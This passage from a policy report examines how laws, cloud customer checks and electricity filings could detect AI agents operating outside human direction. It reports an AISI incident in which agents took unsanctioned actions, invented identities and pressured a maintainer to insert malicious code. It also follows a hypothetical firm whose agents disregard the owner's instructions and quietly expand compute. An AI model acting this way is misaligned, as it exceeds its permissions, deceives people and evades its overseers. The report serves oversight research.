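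The order's legal basis was open to doubt, but no court ruled against it. The Defense Production Act clearly authorizes industrial surveys, but critics could fairly object that Commerce was stretching that power to cover permanent supervision of a civilian industry. This legal doubt probably matters more for any future rule than it did for the lapse. A defence law may support questions about a model that helps design weapons, but it is a poor basis for asking a company like Tarn who approves its invoices.

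The evidence that industry opposition caused the lapse is mixed. OpenAI and Meta publicly opposed SB 1047, and their objections helped make a veto politically comfortable. But the federal rule imposed only a small burden on a few rich companies, and some of them now want a statute. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft from Anthropic that would require incident reports to Commerce and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. The draft would also override some state laws, replacing several sets of duties with one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing House bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

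Newsom gave doubts about computing thresholds as a reason for his veto. Those doubts do not explain the federal lapse well, because legislators kept using the same number afterwards. They did, however, combine it with revenue or research spending, which shifts the duty somewhat towards the large companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to regulate.

### The state laws and the European notification duty

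In September 2025, California passed SB 53, a narrower law than the bill Newsom had vetoed. New York and Illinois followed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act has a notification duty that is closer to the Commerce proposal.

| Law | Main filers | Main filings | Outside check |
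|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, from January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, summaries of risk from internal use | No compulsory audit |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Registration, safety framework, reports on models, incident reports within 72 hours | A state office and a university centre |
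| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's | Independent compliance audits |
| EU AI Act, from August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations | Notice within two weeks, then risk assessments and incident reports | The European Commission |

SB 53 closes one of the gaps in the Commerce proposal. It counts the computing used for later training and other material changes together with the original run, so a developer can't stay under 10²⁶ operations by calling the second stage a new project. It also covers models that are never released to the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

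This summary is the part of current American law most relevant to AI research automation, because internal use includes agents that write a developer's code and run its experiments. But a "catastrophic" risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a developer's agents quietly redirected a tenth of its research computing, the developer would have drifted, but it could truthfully report that it sees no catastrophic risk.

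SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. A critical safety incident involves death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, with one exception. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Few laws come so close to describing an AI system that escapes human direction. These conditions help explain why the Institute for Progress concluded that the law would not have required OpenAI to disclose the July 2026 attack, which began inside an internal evaluation and injured nobody.

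New York gives companies less time and also requires large developers to register. According to The Paypers (2026), they must do so through a state portal by 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect. A new state office will run the scheme, and a centre at Binghamton University will evaluate models independently and help review companies' safety frameworks. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is 0.2 percent of that revenue. The state can also act against a company that fails to register, though a spokesperson would not explain how. Registration gives officials a contact and a list of known developers. Any ownership details they collect through it would have the same limits as FinCEN's register.

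Illinois adds an independent audit of whether developers comply with its safety rules. An audit could make safety filings much more reliable, because someone other than the developer would compare the framework with what staff and systems do. If the framework requires a human to approve every change to an agent's permissions, an auditor can sample the changes and look for the approvals. But a company whose framework has no such requirement may pass the audit without any human approvals.

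The European duty starts at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A cluster at the Commerce threshold would reach that total in about three days at 40 percent utilization. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another provider's model can count as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. A company that only gives a model a bank card and a list of suppliers, as Andon Labs did with Luna, would not have to notify anyone.

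### What SB 53 produced in its first year

SB 53 has made safety frameworks and reports on new models public, and it has given other states a law they can copy. It has produced much less public information about incidents. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymized summary until 2027, so in December 2026 the public still did not know how many incidents had been reported or whether any involved deception by a model.

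The law's supporters already want more from it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into effect (Ziosi et al., 2026), calls its basic method sound. Under that method, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. The report also finds that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Officials still had to work out which companies to cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how to sort urgent reports from trivial ones. These are large gaps for a law meant to generate evidence, although one year is a short time to test it.

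Newsom asked for stronger rules less than 14 months after he signed the law. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes his recommendations of 18 November 2026, which include wider incident reporting, independent testing during training as well as before release, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. They would also let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. California has separately enacted a framework for independent verification organizations and a register of AI auditors. Newsom had rejected compulsory audits in 2024. Since then, models had escaped from tests in dozens of incidents, which probably did more to change his position than anything companies had filed.

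### The federal position in December 2026

Washington had no general reporting statute for frontier developers, but it still intervened in their work. In June the administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to CNA. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor with enough access could learn far more about who directs a developer's research than BIS could have learned from a quarterly email, but much would depend on what the auditors must examine and whom they must tell. A later president could also drop the task force's deadline as easily as Biden's order was dropped.

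Three bills would replace it with something more durable. All would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable change from earlier proposals.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to "maintain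 specified levels of meaningful human oversight".

That last power is the closest any of the three comes to regulating human direction itself. To use it, officials would have to define "levels" of oversight, and the metrics for AI research automation are the obvious candidates. Officials could set a minimum share of outputs for human review, or a minimum catch rate for planted errors. A resident evaluator could check these figures against the company's logs instead of waiting for the company to send them.

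Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would set up a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with testing done by independent organizations. Requiring approval before release is a sensible way to protect customers, but by then the developer may have been using research agents internally for months.

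The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, has changed the most. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the July version, calls it "a visibility bill at heart". Any developer whose training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations would have to report on its models and on incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and have an independent audit every year. In an emergency the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

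The July version would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's November revision would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The revision would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

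Small differences in wording could determine whether these laws cover AI systems used inside a company. The separate AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass soon, would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the July attack, in which an unreleased model broke out of a test. Broadband Breakfast's account suggests that the bill would not cover a repeat of that attack. A reporting duty tied to release or sale usually won't apply to a developer that keeps its most capable agents for its own research.

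Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes rules outlined by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that would apply earlier. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. Unlike a filing deadline alone, the waiting period would give someone time to read the assessment.

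None of the bills was close to becoming law. Those introduced in the outgoing Congress expire in early January unless it passes them first, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next one. Democrats will control both chambers, but they will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, and SAFE was the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. Most of SAFE's provisions would take effect only 18 months after enactment.

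## Can cloud customer checks recognize an account run by an AI agent?

Reports on training runs depend on developers describing themselves accurately. A cloud provider can sometimes show that a customer's report is wrong, because it knows which machines the account used and how the customer paid for them. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of "infrastructure as a service", which means rented processing, storage and networks on which customers run their own software.

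The order was a response to foreign hackers who, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), were renting American servers to steal data and spy, then quickly moving to new ones. Some rented through foreign resellers, which might keep no record of their customers' identities. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who train large models. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a single rule to implement both orders.

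### What the proposed rule would have required

The text is reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Every American provider would have needed a written customer identification program with these steps:

1. Establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are American. The test for a beneficial owner is the one in the Corporate Transparency Act. If everyone is American, the rest of the rule doesn't apply.
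2. Collect each foreign customer's name, address, beneficial owners, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and the internet address, date and time of every login or administrative action.
3. Check this information before opening the account, using documents, other methods or both, until there is a "reasonable belief" about who the customer is.
4. Refuse, restrict, watch or close accounts whose holders it cannot identify.
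5. Recheck the information periodically, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or was last used.
6. Certify the program to Commerce every year, and report how many foreign customers remain unidentified.

Foreign resellers would have needed the same kind of program. The law firm DWT points out that Commerce could not have enforced this requirement against resellers directly and would have relied on their American suppliers to enforce it. A supplier that knew a reseller had not fixed its problems would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

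Unlike most computing thresholds, the training reports would have covered work that began as something smaller. A provider would have had 15 days to report once it knew that a foreign customer's work could produce a large model useful for cyberattacks. In one of the rule's examples, an American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign company and realizes partway through that the model will meet the technical conditions. The deal becomes reportable at that point. Commerce left the technical conditions for later.

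Suppose that Tarn's owner were a Canadian living in Toronto, and that Tarn's agents had used its cloud account to train such a model. The provider would have sent Commerce the owner's name, the estimated number of operations and the expected dates. Under the rule, providers were also expected to notify customers when they disclosed identifying information. But the notice would probably have gone to the email address on the account, and Tarn's agents may be the only ones who read messages sent there.

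In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the training reports. The identity checks are based on Trump's own order, which he left in place, but that part of the rule also appears to be unfinished. The tracker AGORA, whose copy of the text dates from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. Digital Policy Alert, another tracker, lists it as having been in "processing consultation" since 29 April 2024, when the consultation closed.

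Few of the groups that commented were happy with the proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about privacy and the effects on business. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology think tank ITIF shared the goal but expected the measures to be ineffective. Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University, supported the identity checks despite their limitations. They wanted Commerce to delay requiring the training reports until allied countries had matching rules, presumably because customers could otherwise rent elsewhere.

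The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) preferred an option already in the proposal, which would let the Commerce Department exempt a provider from the identity checks if it ran an approved program for detecting "red flags", such as anomalous activity on an account. The Chamber thought good security practice would work better than collecting identity documents. It may well be right about AI agents, because monitoring an account gives the provider some information about what the account is doing, which a copy of a passport does not.

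### The account holder and the operator

The rule defines a customer as an individual or entity that contracts for an account. An AI agent is neither, so the provider would record the human or company responsible for the contract, and it would record very little if that company were American. Tarn, as originally described, had an American owner, so the checks would have ended at the first step. Andon Market would probably not have been checked at all, because it bought access to a finished AI model rather than renting machines to run its own software.

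Of the required items, only the login records describe who or what operates the account. They might show administrative activity on Tarn's account every few minutes, day and night, from Tarn's own servers. That would suggest software, but not necessarily an AI agent. Cloud customers have used ordinary scripts to start and stop machines for years, so a provider that flagged every automated account would flag most of its larger customers.

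What a check can reveal depends on how the agent came to be using the account.

| Check | Agent uses its owner's account with permission | Agent exceeds its permission on that account | Agent holds an account under a false or borrowed identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Owner's genuine papers | The same papers | False papers, or genuine papers of someone else |
| Payment | Owner's card or bank account | The same, perhaps with larger bills | A payment source that may not match the name |
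| Live video | Owner's face, if the provider asks | The same face | No matching person, unless somebody helps or the check fails |
| Behavior over time | Automated use in a steady pattern | Perhaps growth or new kinds of work | Perhaps signs of abuse, but no history to compare |

If an AI agent is permitted, a customer check has no violation to find, and a strict check can do harm. A cloud provider that required a live human at every login would shut out honest agents, much as a BankID requirement shut out Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café.

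An agent that exceeds its permission presents the same papers, card and face as one that doesn't. Only its behavior can differ, and the provider can't compare that behavior with the owner's instructions because it doesn't know them. Tarn is a harder case because its agents never exceeded their permission in the technical sense. They disregarded an instruction about new lines of business that only they and the owner knew about. To the cloud provider, Tarn looked like a customer that was doing well and buying more.

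Document and video checks have a real chance of catching false identities, because there is a mismatch to find. Most providers don't check that thoroughly. Companies and others who commented on an earlier version told the Bureau of Industry and Security that there was no uniform practice, and that new customers normally had to supply an email address and a means of payment. Some also doubted that identity checks would stop savvy attackers. A borrowed identity is harder to detect than an invented one, particularly if its real owner cooperates.

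### What happened when testers gave agents the opportunity

RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, including obtaining computing power without human help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which includes results from the third quarter of 2025, found that several of these skills were improving, but only in controlled and simplified settings.

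Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the overall success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. That figure covers a whole set of tasks, so it does not measure how often agents can pass identity checks. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. It also had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. These results are more than a year old, and success rates were rising fast enough for a year to make a difference.

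Newer evidence came by accident. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI was running a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge, and some of them started acting against real people and organizations on the live internet. AISI counted the results as follows:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Runs of the test, across several models | 122 |
| Runs with unsanctioned actions | 10 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 19 |
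| Actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 17 |
| Actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber safeguards switched off | 2 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to help get it approved. According to Scientific American, the agent, which ran on Mythos 5, had researched the project's maintainers and pressured one of them. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm.

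About 8 percent of runs went wrong. AISI pooled several models and nearly all the trouble came from one, so this is not the rate for any particular model. AISI's summary refers to one challenge, but its technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, refers to two.

The incident shows that an agent may invent people when doing so is useful, without anyone asking it to. It doesn't show that such an agent could open a cloud account, because the invented identities had to persuade a volunteer programmer, not a provider that required a passport and a working card. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity stretched over four days in July. Some of it seems to have gone unnoticed for a while, even at an institute whose job is to watch agents closely. A cloud provider checking the behavior of a million accounts would probably take longer to notice.

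### A genuine customer with somebody else behind it

People already hide behind cloud customers without using AI. Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, has faced allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents investigated it for months over suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 23 November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it. The allegations remain unproven, but the arrangement they describe requires no false papers, because the customer on file is a real company and the uncertainty is about who uses the machines.

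Chinese companies often didn't need to smuggle the chips they were not allowed to buy. They could apparently rent them in data centers elsewhere in Asia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American officials had advised that the export rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

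An interim rule published on 19 November changed this. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if it knows that the center will give companies based in China, or with a parent there, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Companies from certain other countries, and from Macau, count too. The unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 this gives

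990 × 16 ≈ 1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800,

so about 760 of the chips reach the limit. For the newer B200 it takes about 330. The 2024 threshold for computing clusters was at least 51,000 H100s. Multiplying by the number of bits also removes that proposal's ambiguity about number formats.

Suppliers must also find out about their customers' customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that Commerce expects them to keep records of a foreign data center's own identity checks, including who directly or indirectly owns its customers. If the data center can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve the doubt before going ahead. A center that later starts serving restricted customers needs permission to do so. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that centers already serving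 such customers have 90 days to get a license.

This rule is more thorough than the 2024 proposal and accounts for changes after the first sale, but it still traces ownership only up to a parent company. A Singapore firm run by AI agents for an absent owner in Ohio would answer every question satisfactorily.

### How banks have done with the same method

The 2024 proposal borrowed its terms from banking. American banks have had to run customer identification programs since 2003, and they too must form a "reasonable belief" about who each customer is. Arbel and colleagues make the same comparison when they describe "thin" identity. Banks must also monitor accounts after opening them and report suspicious transactions, which the cloud proposal mostly did not require.

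The record suggests that monitoring accounts matters at least as much as checking identity documents, and that banks are tempted to skimp on it. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to failures in its controls against money laundering. According to the Justice Department, the bank had left 92 percent of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, out of its automated monitoring for six years, and three laundering networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. Prosecutors pick bad cases, so this one doesn't show how the average bank performs. More broadly, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 percent of the money criminals laundered. That estimate leaves out any laundering the checks deterred, which nobody has measured well.

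Drift would be harder for a bank or a cloud provider to spot than laundering. Launderers tend to move money in recognizable ways, and investigators have decades of examples to compare, but nobody has a collection of accounts known to have drifted. A monitoring system could be trained to detect that Tarn's cloud use had changed, but it would have no basis for classifying the change as unwelcome.

### Giving agents identities of their own

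If a provider can't tell from outside that an agent is operating an account, the agent could identify itself. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information that others may want before dealing with it, including any history of incidents. A cloud provider could then log which instance enlarged an account and ask about that instance if something went wrong.

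Few agents do anything like this now. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most had no documented practice of telling outsiders by default that they were AI systems. A missing identifier is therefore no evidence that a human is at work, and it would become informative only if nearly all legitimate agents carried one. Even then, anyone could run an openly available model without an identifier, and those with the most to hide would do so. Identifiers also raise a privacy objection, because tracking an agent from site to site also tracks the person it works for.

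It is also unclear what the identifier should belong to, because agents are hard to count. Arbel and colleagues note that even one conversation can jump between chips in different parts of the world. They think schemes like Chan's might tie acts to humans, but would not pick out lasting agents with goals of their own. The tie to a human may be enough for a cloud provider.

Authenticated delegation makes this tie more explicit. In 2025, Tobin South and co-authors proposed extending the standards that let a person log in to one website with an account from another. The human would log in and issue the agent a credential stating whose agent it is and what it may do. The provider would check the credential whenever the agent placed an order. The credential resembles the permissions in the A-corp registry but needs no new kind of company. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and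 Technology, which writes technical standards for American industry, asked for comments on applying current identity and authorization standards to agents. Companies will be free to ignore the result unless a law or contract requires them to follow it.

Delegation would help most when an agent exceeds its permission, provided that someone had written the permission down precisely. People tend not to do this because narrow permissions interrupt the work, and an owner who has already approved ten requests in a morning may well grant everything. An agent can also pass part of its authority to other agents, creating a chain that is hard to understand even though each link is valid. At Tarn, a credential that read "may buy cloud capacity up to the monthly limit" would have been valid for all eighteen months.

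An expiry date might work better than a more detailed description. Suppose authority to enlarge a cloud account lapsed every 90 days unless an officer renewed it in person, and the provider, not the agents, wrote the renewal notice. Tarn would have had to renew about six times during its drift. Around the ninth month, the provider could have stated in the notice how much more capacity the company was renting than at the last renewal, and the finance chief would have read that figure without the agents' "optimization" label.

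Officers may renew without reading the notice, just as they may approve invoices without reading them. Providers also have little reason to offer this voluntarily, since they earn more when an account grows and questioning it would annoy good customers. A legal duty could overcome that reluctance, but it would have to cover domestic customers, whom the 2024 proposal excluded at its first step. The notice would also describe only the rented machines, and most of Tarn's drift happened at its own 80-megawatt site, where the cloud provider had no account to check.

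## Do electricity connection filings expose hidden computing capacity?

The local electricity utility knew about Tarn's site before it opened, because a company can't draw 80 megawatts until somebody builds the lines and transformers. At full power for a year, the site would use about 0.7 terawatt-hours, as much as 67,000 American homes. A company can rent chips under another name, but the chips still need electricity, so electricity records appeal to people who want governments to keep track of computing.

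Texas has one of the most detailed rules on large electricity connections, Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) describes the law's aims as supporting business, limiting the cost of lines that end up unused, and keeping the grid reliable, not finding hidden computers.

### What a large site files in Texas

The law applies to customers who want a new or larger connection that would take the total load at a single site above 75 megawatts. The commission can lower that number, and it writes the detailed standards in its rule 25.194. A version of the bill from the Texas Legislature sets out what the standards must contain. For a customer, the steps are roughly these:

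1. Apply to the local utility, pay at least $100,000 for a first study, and show a right to use the land, such as a lease.
2. Tell the utility about any similar request elsewhere in Texas that, if it succeeded, would lead the customer to change, delay or withdraw this one. The customer may leave out or anonymize competitively sensitive details.
3. Commit money towards the new lines, for example as security for each megawatt. The customer gets back what remains as the site reaches agreed levels of demand.
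4. Wait for the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to study the project. According to Utility Dive, ERCOT now studies projects of 75 megawatts or more in batches and expects to publish the transmission plan for the first batch in autumn 2027.
5. After connecting, describe any on-site backup generators that cannot export to the grid and can carry at least half the site's demand. In an emergency, ERCOT can have the customer run them or cut its load.

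The refunds give the utility a reason to track a site's growth for the first few years. After that, the customer doesn't have to file anything more unless it wants a bigger connection. Only the utility, ERCOT and the commission see the details, because the law exempts customer-specific information from public-records requests.

Tarn would have filed none of this if it had connected before the law passed. If it had connected later, it would have truthfully reported 80 megawatts, land it was entitled to use, and no rival request. It needed no new connection during the eighteen months of drift because the agents were using power the owner had already arranged.

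### How much computing fits under 75 megawatts

An official who knows a site's power supply can estimate the maximum computing capacity it could support. Nvidia rates a server with eight of its B200 chips at a maximum of about 14.3 kilowatts, or 1.8 per chip. Adding a tenth for cooling and other equipment gives about 2 kilowatts per chip, compared with 1.4 for the older H100. The last column of the table shows the power needed for 10²⁰ operations a second, the Commerce Department's proposed threshold for clusters.

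| Chip | Number format | Chips on 75 MW | Peak operations a second on 75 MW | Power needed for 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | about 54,000 | 5.3 × 10¹⁹ | 141 MW |
| H100 | 8-bit | about 54,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 71 MW |
| B200 | 16-bit | about 37,500 | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 89 MW |
| B200 | 8-bit | about 37,500 | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 44 MW |

The Texas and Commerce thresholds happen to match well for H100s in the 8-bit format. With B200s, a company could reach the Commerce threshold on 44 megawatts and never trigger the Texas rule. Legislators would have to lower a megawatt threshold whenever chips become more efficient if they want it to keep covering the same amount of computing.

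These are upper limits, because the building might instead contain older chips, ordinary web servers or empty racks.

### Finding data centers from outside

A data center can easily keep a large power supply secret from everyone except its utility, which is hard to hide it from. In 2026 ERCOT audited Texas data centers on the governor's orders, asking more than 250 questions about power, water, tax breaks and other subjects. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95 percent of the projects responded. ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects whether it could publish each project's energy and water use, noise levels and coordinates. By 3 December only six projects were willing. ERCOT offered to publish the county instead of the exact location, but publication remains optional, and the state will not release a list of the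 projects that refuse.

The high response rate is encouraging for regulators but doesn't show that the answers were accurate. Outside researchers have much less information. Gianluca Guidi of Harvard, who led a national study of the largest data centers, complained of "very little facility-level information" about their environmental footprint, according to WVTF's *Study reveals just how much energy Virginia’s data centers use* (2026).

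His team started with 675 candidate sites from a commercial data vendor, according to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity*. Using satellite images and maps of building footprints, it confirmed 403 as "hyperscale", meaning very large sites that serve the big cloud and internet companies. The 60 percent confirmed is not a detection rate, because some of the other 272 sites may have been too small or not yet built. The study also can't show how many data centers are missing from every list, because the team started from an existing list.

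The researchers had no meter readings either, so they multiplied each site's maximum capacity by the hours in a year and by an estimate of how hard the machines were running. ConsumerAffairs' *Large data centers used nearly 2% of U.S. electricity, Harvard-led study estimates* gives the result as 82 terawatt-hours for the year to April 2025, with a range of 68 to 99. The average site had a capacity of 39.9 megawatts, so the range corresponds to machines running at between 48 and 70 percent of capacity. At those rates, a site as large as Tarn's would draw between 39 and 56 megawatts. The gap of about 18 megawatts is nearly as large as the 20 that Tarn's tests were using by the ninth month, so an observer with this method could hardly have told whether the tests were running.

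Heat is a better sign of activity than the size of a building. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published thermal images of xAI's data center in Memphis that it said showed 33 gas turbines in operation. xAI had applied for a permit covering 15. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the capacity of the largest AI sites partly by counting the cooling units visible in satellite pictures. Both methods require knowing where to look, and they work best on very large sites that are already in the news.

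Regulators could also estimate how much computing capacity goes unreported without finding the sites themselves. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) calculates national data center consumption from shipments of computing equipment and the power each device uses. Its estimate for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8 percent of the country's electricity. If a future government survey found much less consumption than the shipments implied, either the model would be wrong or many sites would have failed to report.

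### Federal and European reporting

In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees electricity transmission between states, ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for connecting data centers and other large users, or propose new ones. ERCOT was not among them because it falls under the Texas commission. The orders concern how quickly users are connected, who pays for the connections, and how to treat customers that have their own generators. The orders did not themselves change any operator's rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. Operators had until 17 August to respond, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026), and could ask for a pause of up to 90 days.

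Each operator also had to report on how it would secure enough generation for large users. These reports mostly cover power plants and contain little information about what any one customer is doing. FERC lets each operator define "large load" for itself, so a site that counts as large in one region may not in another.

A registry may fill part of this gap. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), relaying an article from the legal site JD Supra, reports that FERC has approved a proposal for utilities to report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a registry of large loads. It also reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December requiring the Energy Information Administration (EIA) to add computing sites to a form that utilities already file. This second-hand account gives little detail, but if it is right, utilities, not data centers, would provide both sets of records.

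In March 2026, EIA also began surveying data centers directly, through voluntary pilots covering 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. EIA (2026) told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter that the topics include yearly electricity use, servers, cooling and on-site generation. It planned a second round in at least three more states by the end of September, followed by a mandatory national survey.

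EIA published its proposal for that survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every American data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. EIA expects 1,400 filers to spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on it, at a total cost of $1,158,268. The average of 8.7 hours and $827 per filer is very little for the owner of a data center. The notice doesn't specify whether answering would be compulsory. EIA is accepting comments until 26 January 2027.

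A yearly survey would measure capacity much better than the Texas rule, because it would cover both old and new sites, including most of the large ones that Texas exempts. Tarn would have to respond even if it had not asked for more power.

The European Union already has a similar requirement. Since 2024, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their energy use, water use and waste heat to a European database each year, along with the names of their owners and operators. The European Commission estimates that only about a third of the sites that should have reported in the first round did so. ERCOT got answers from 95 percent of the developers it asked, but the two rates aren't quite comparable. ERCOT already knew these developers, and many still needed its approval to connect, whereas the Commission had to estimate how many data centers existed.

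### Capacity that never reaches the file

A site that makes all its own electricity needs no grid connection. ERCOT told Utility Dive that sites with no link to the grid would generally fall outside its process, although the Texas commission might still require them to register. TechRadar's *So much for green AI* reports that the Harvard-led study also left out data centers with their own off-grid gas plants. Gas plants leave other records, such as air permits and fuel contracts, but an official would have to think to look there for a data center.

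Data centers that share a site with an existing power plant attract more attention. In July 2026 the Texas commission ruled on a second data center planned beside a 265.5-megawatt generator. Together, the two data centers would need about 525 megawatts. The developer wanted to avoid the limits that applied to the first, but Utility Dive reports that the commission required the second to be able to shed its whole load within 30 minutes in an emergency, by physical disconnection if necessary.

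Customers can also stay below the threshold. A customer could put 35,000 B200s at each of two 70-megawatt sites without having to file for either under the Texas rule, which counts the load at a single site. Half of the 403 data centers in the Harvard-led study had a capacity of 36 megawatts or less, so small sites are normal even among the largest companies and are not evidence of evasion. An AI agent told to open a data center quickly and cheaply might choose 70 megawatts simply to avoid the fee and the wait. One remedy, described in a survey on the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's website, is a clause that adds up the demand of a company and its affiliates across several sites. Such clauses work if the utility knows which companies are affiliated.

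The queue in Texas has the opposite problem of showing far too much. ERCOT was tracking more than 200 gigawatts of large requests in February 2026, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT Wants Better Information, Clarity from Large Loads* (2026), and more than 438 gigawatts by June. As of 2023, the grid's record demand was about 85 gigawatts. Data centers made up nearly 90 percent of the June total, enough power for almost 200 million B200s. Developers will build far less than that, because some apply in several places and keep the best offer, and others apply before they have a tenant or the money.

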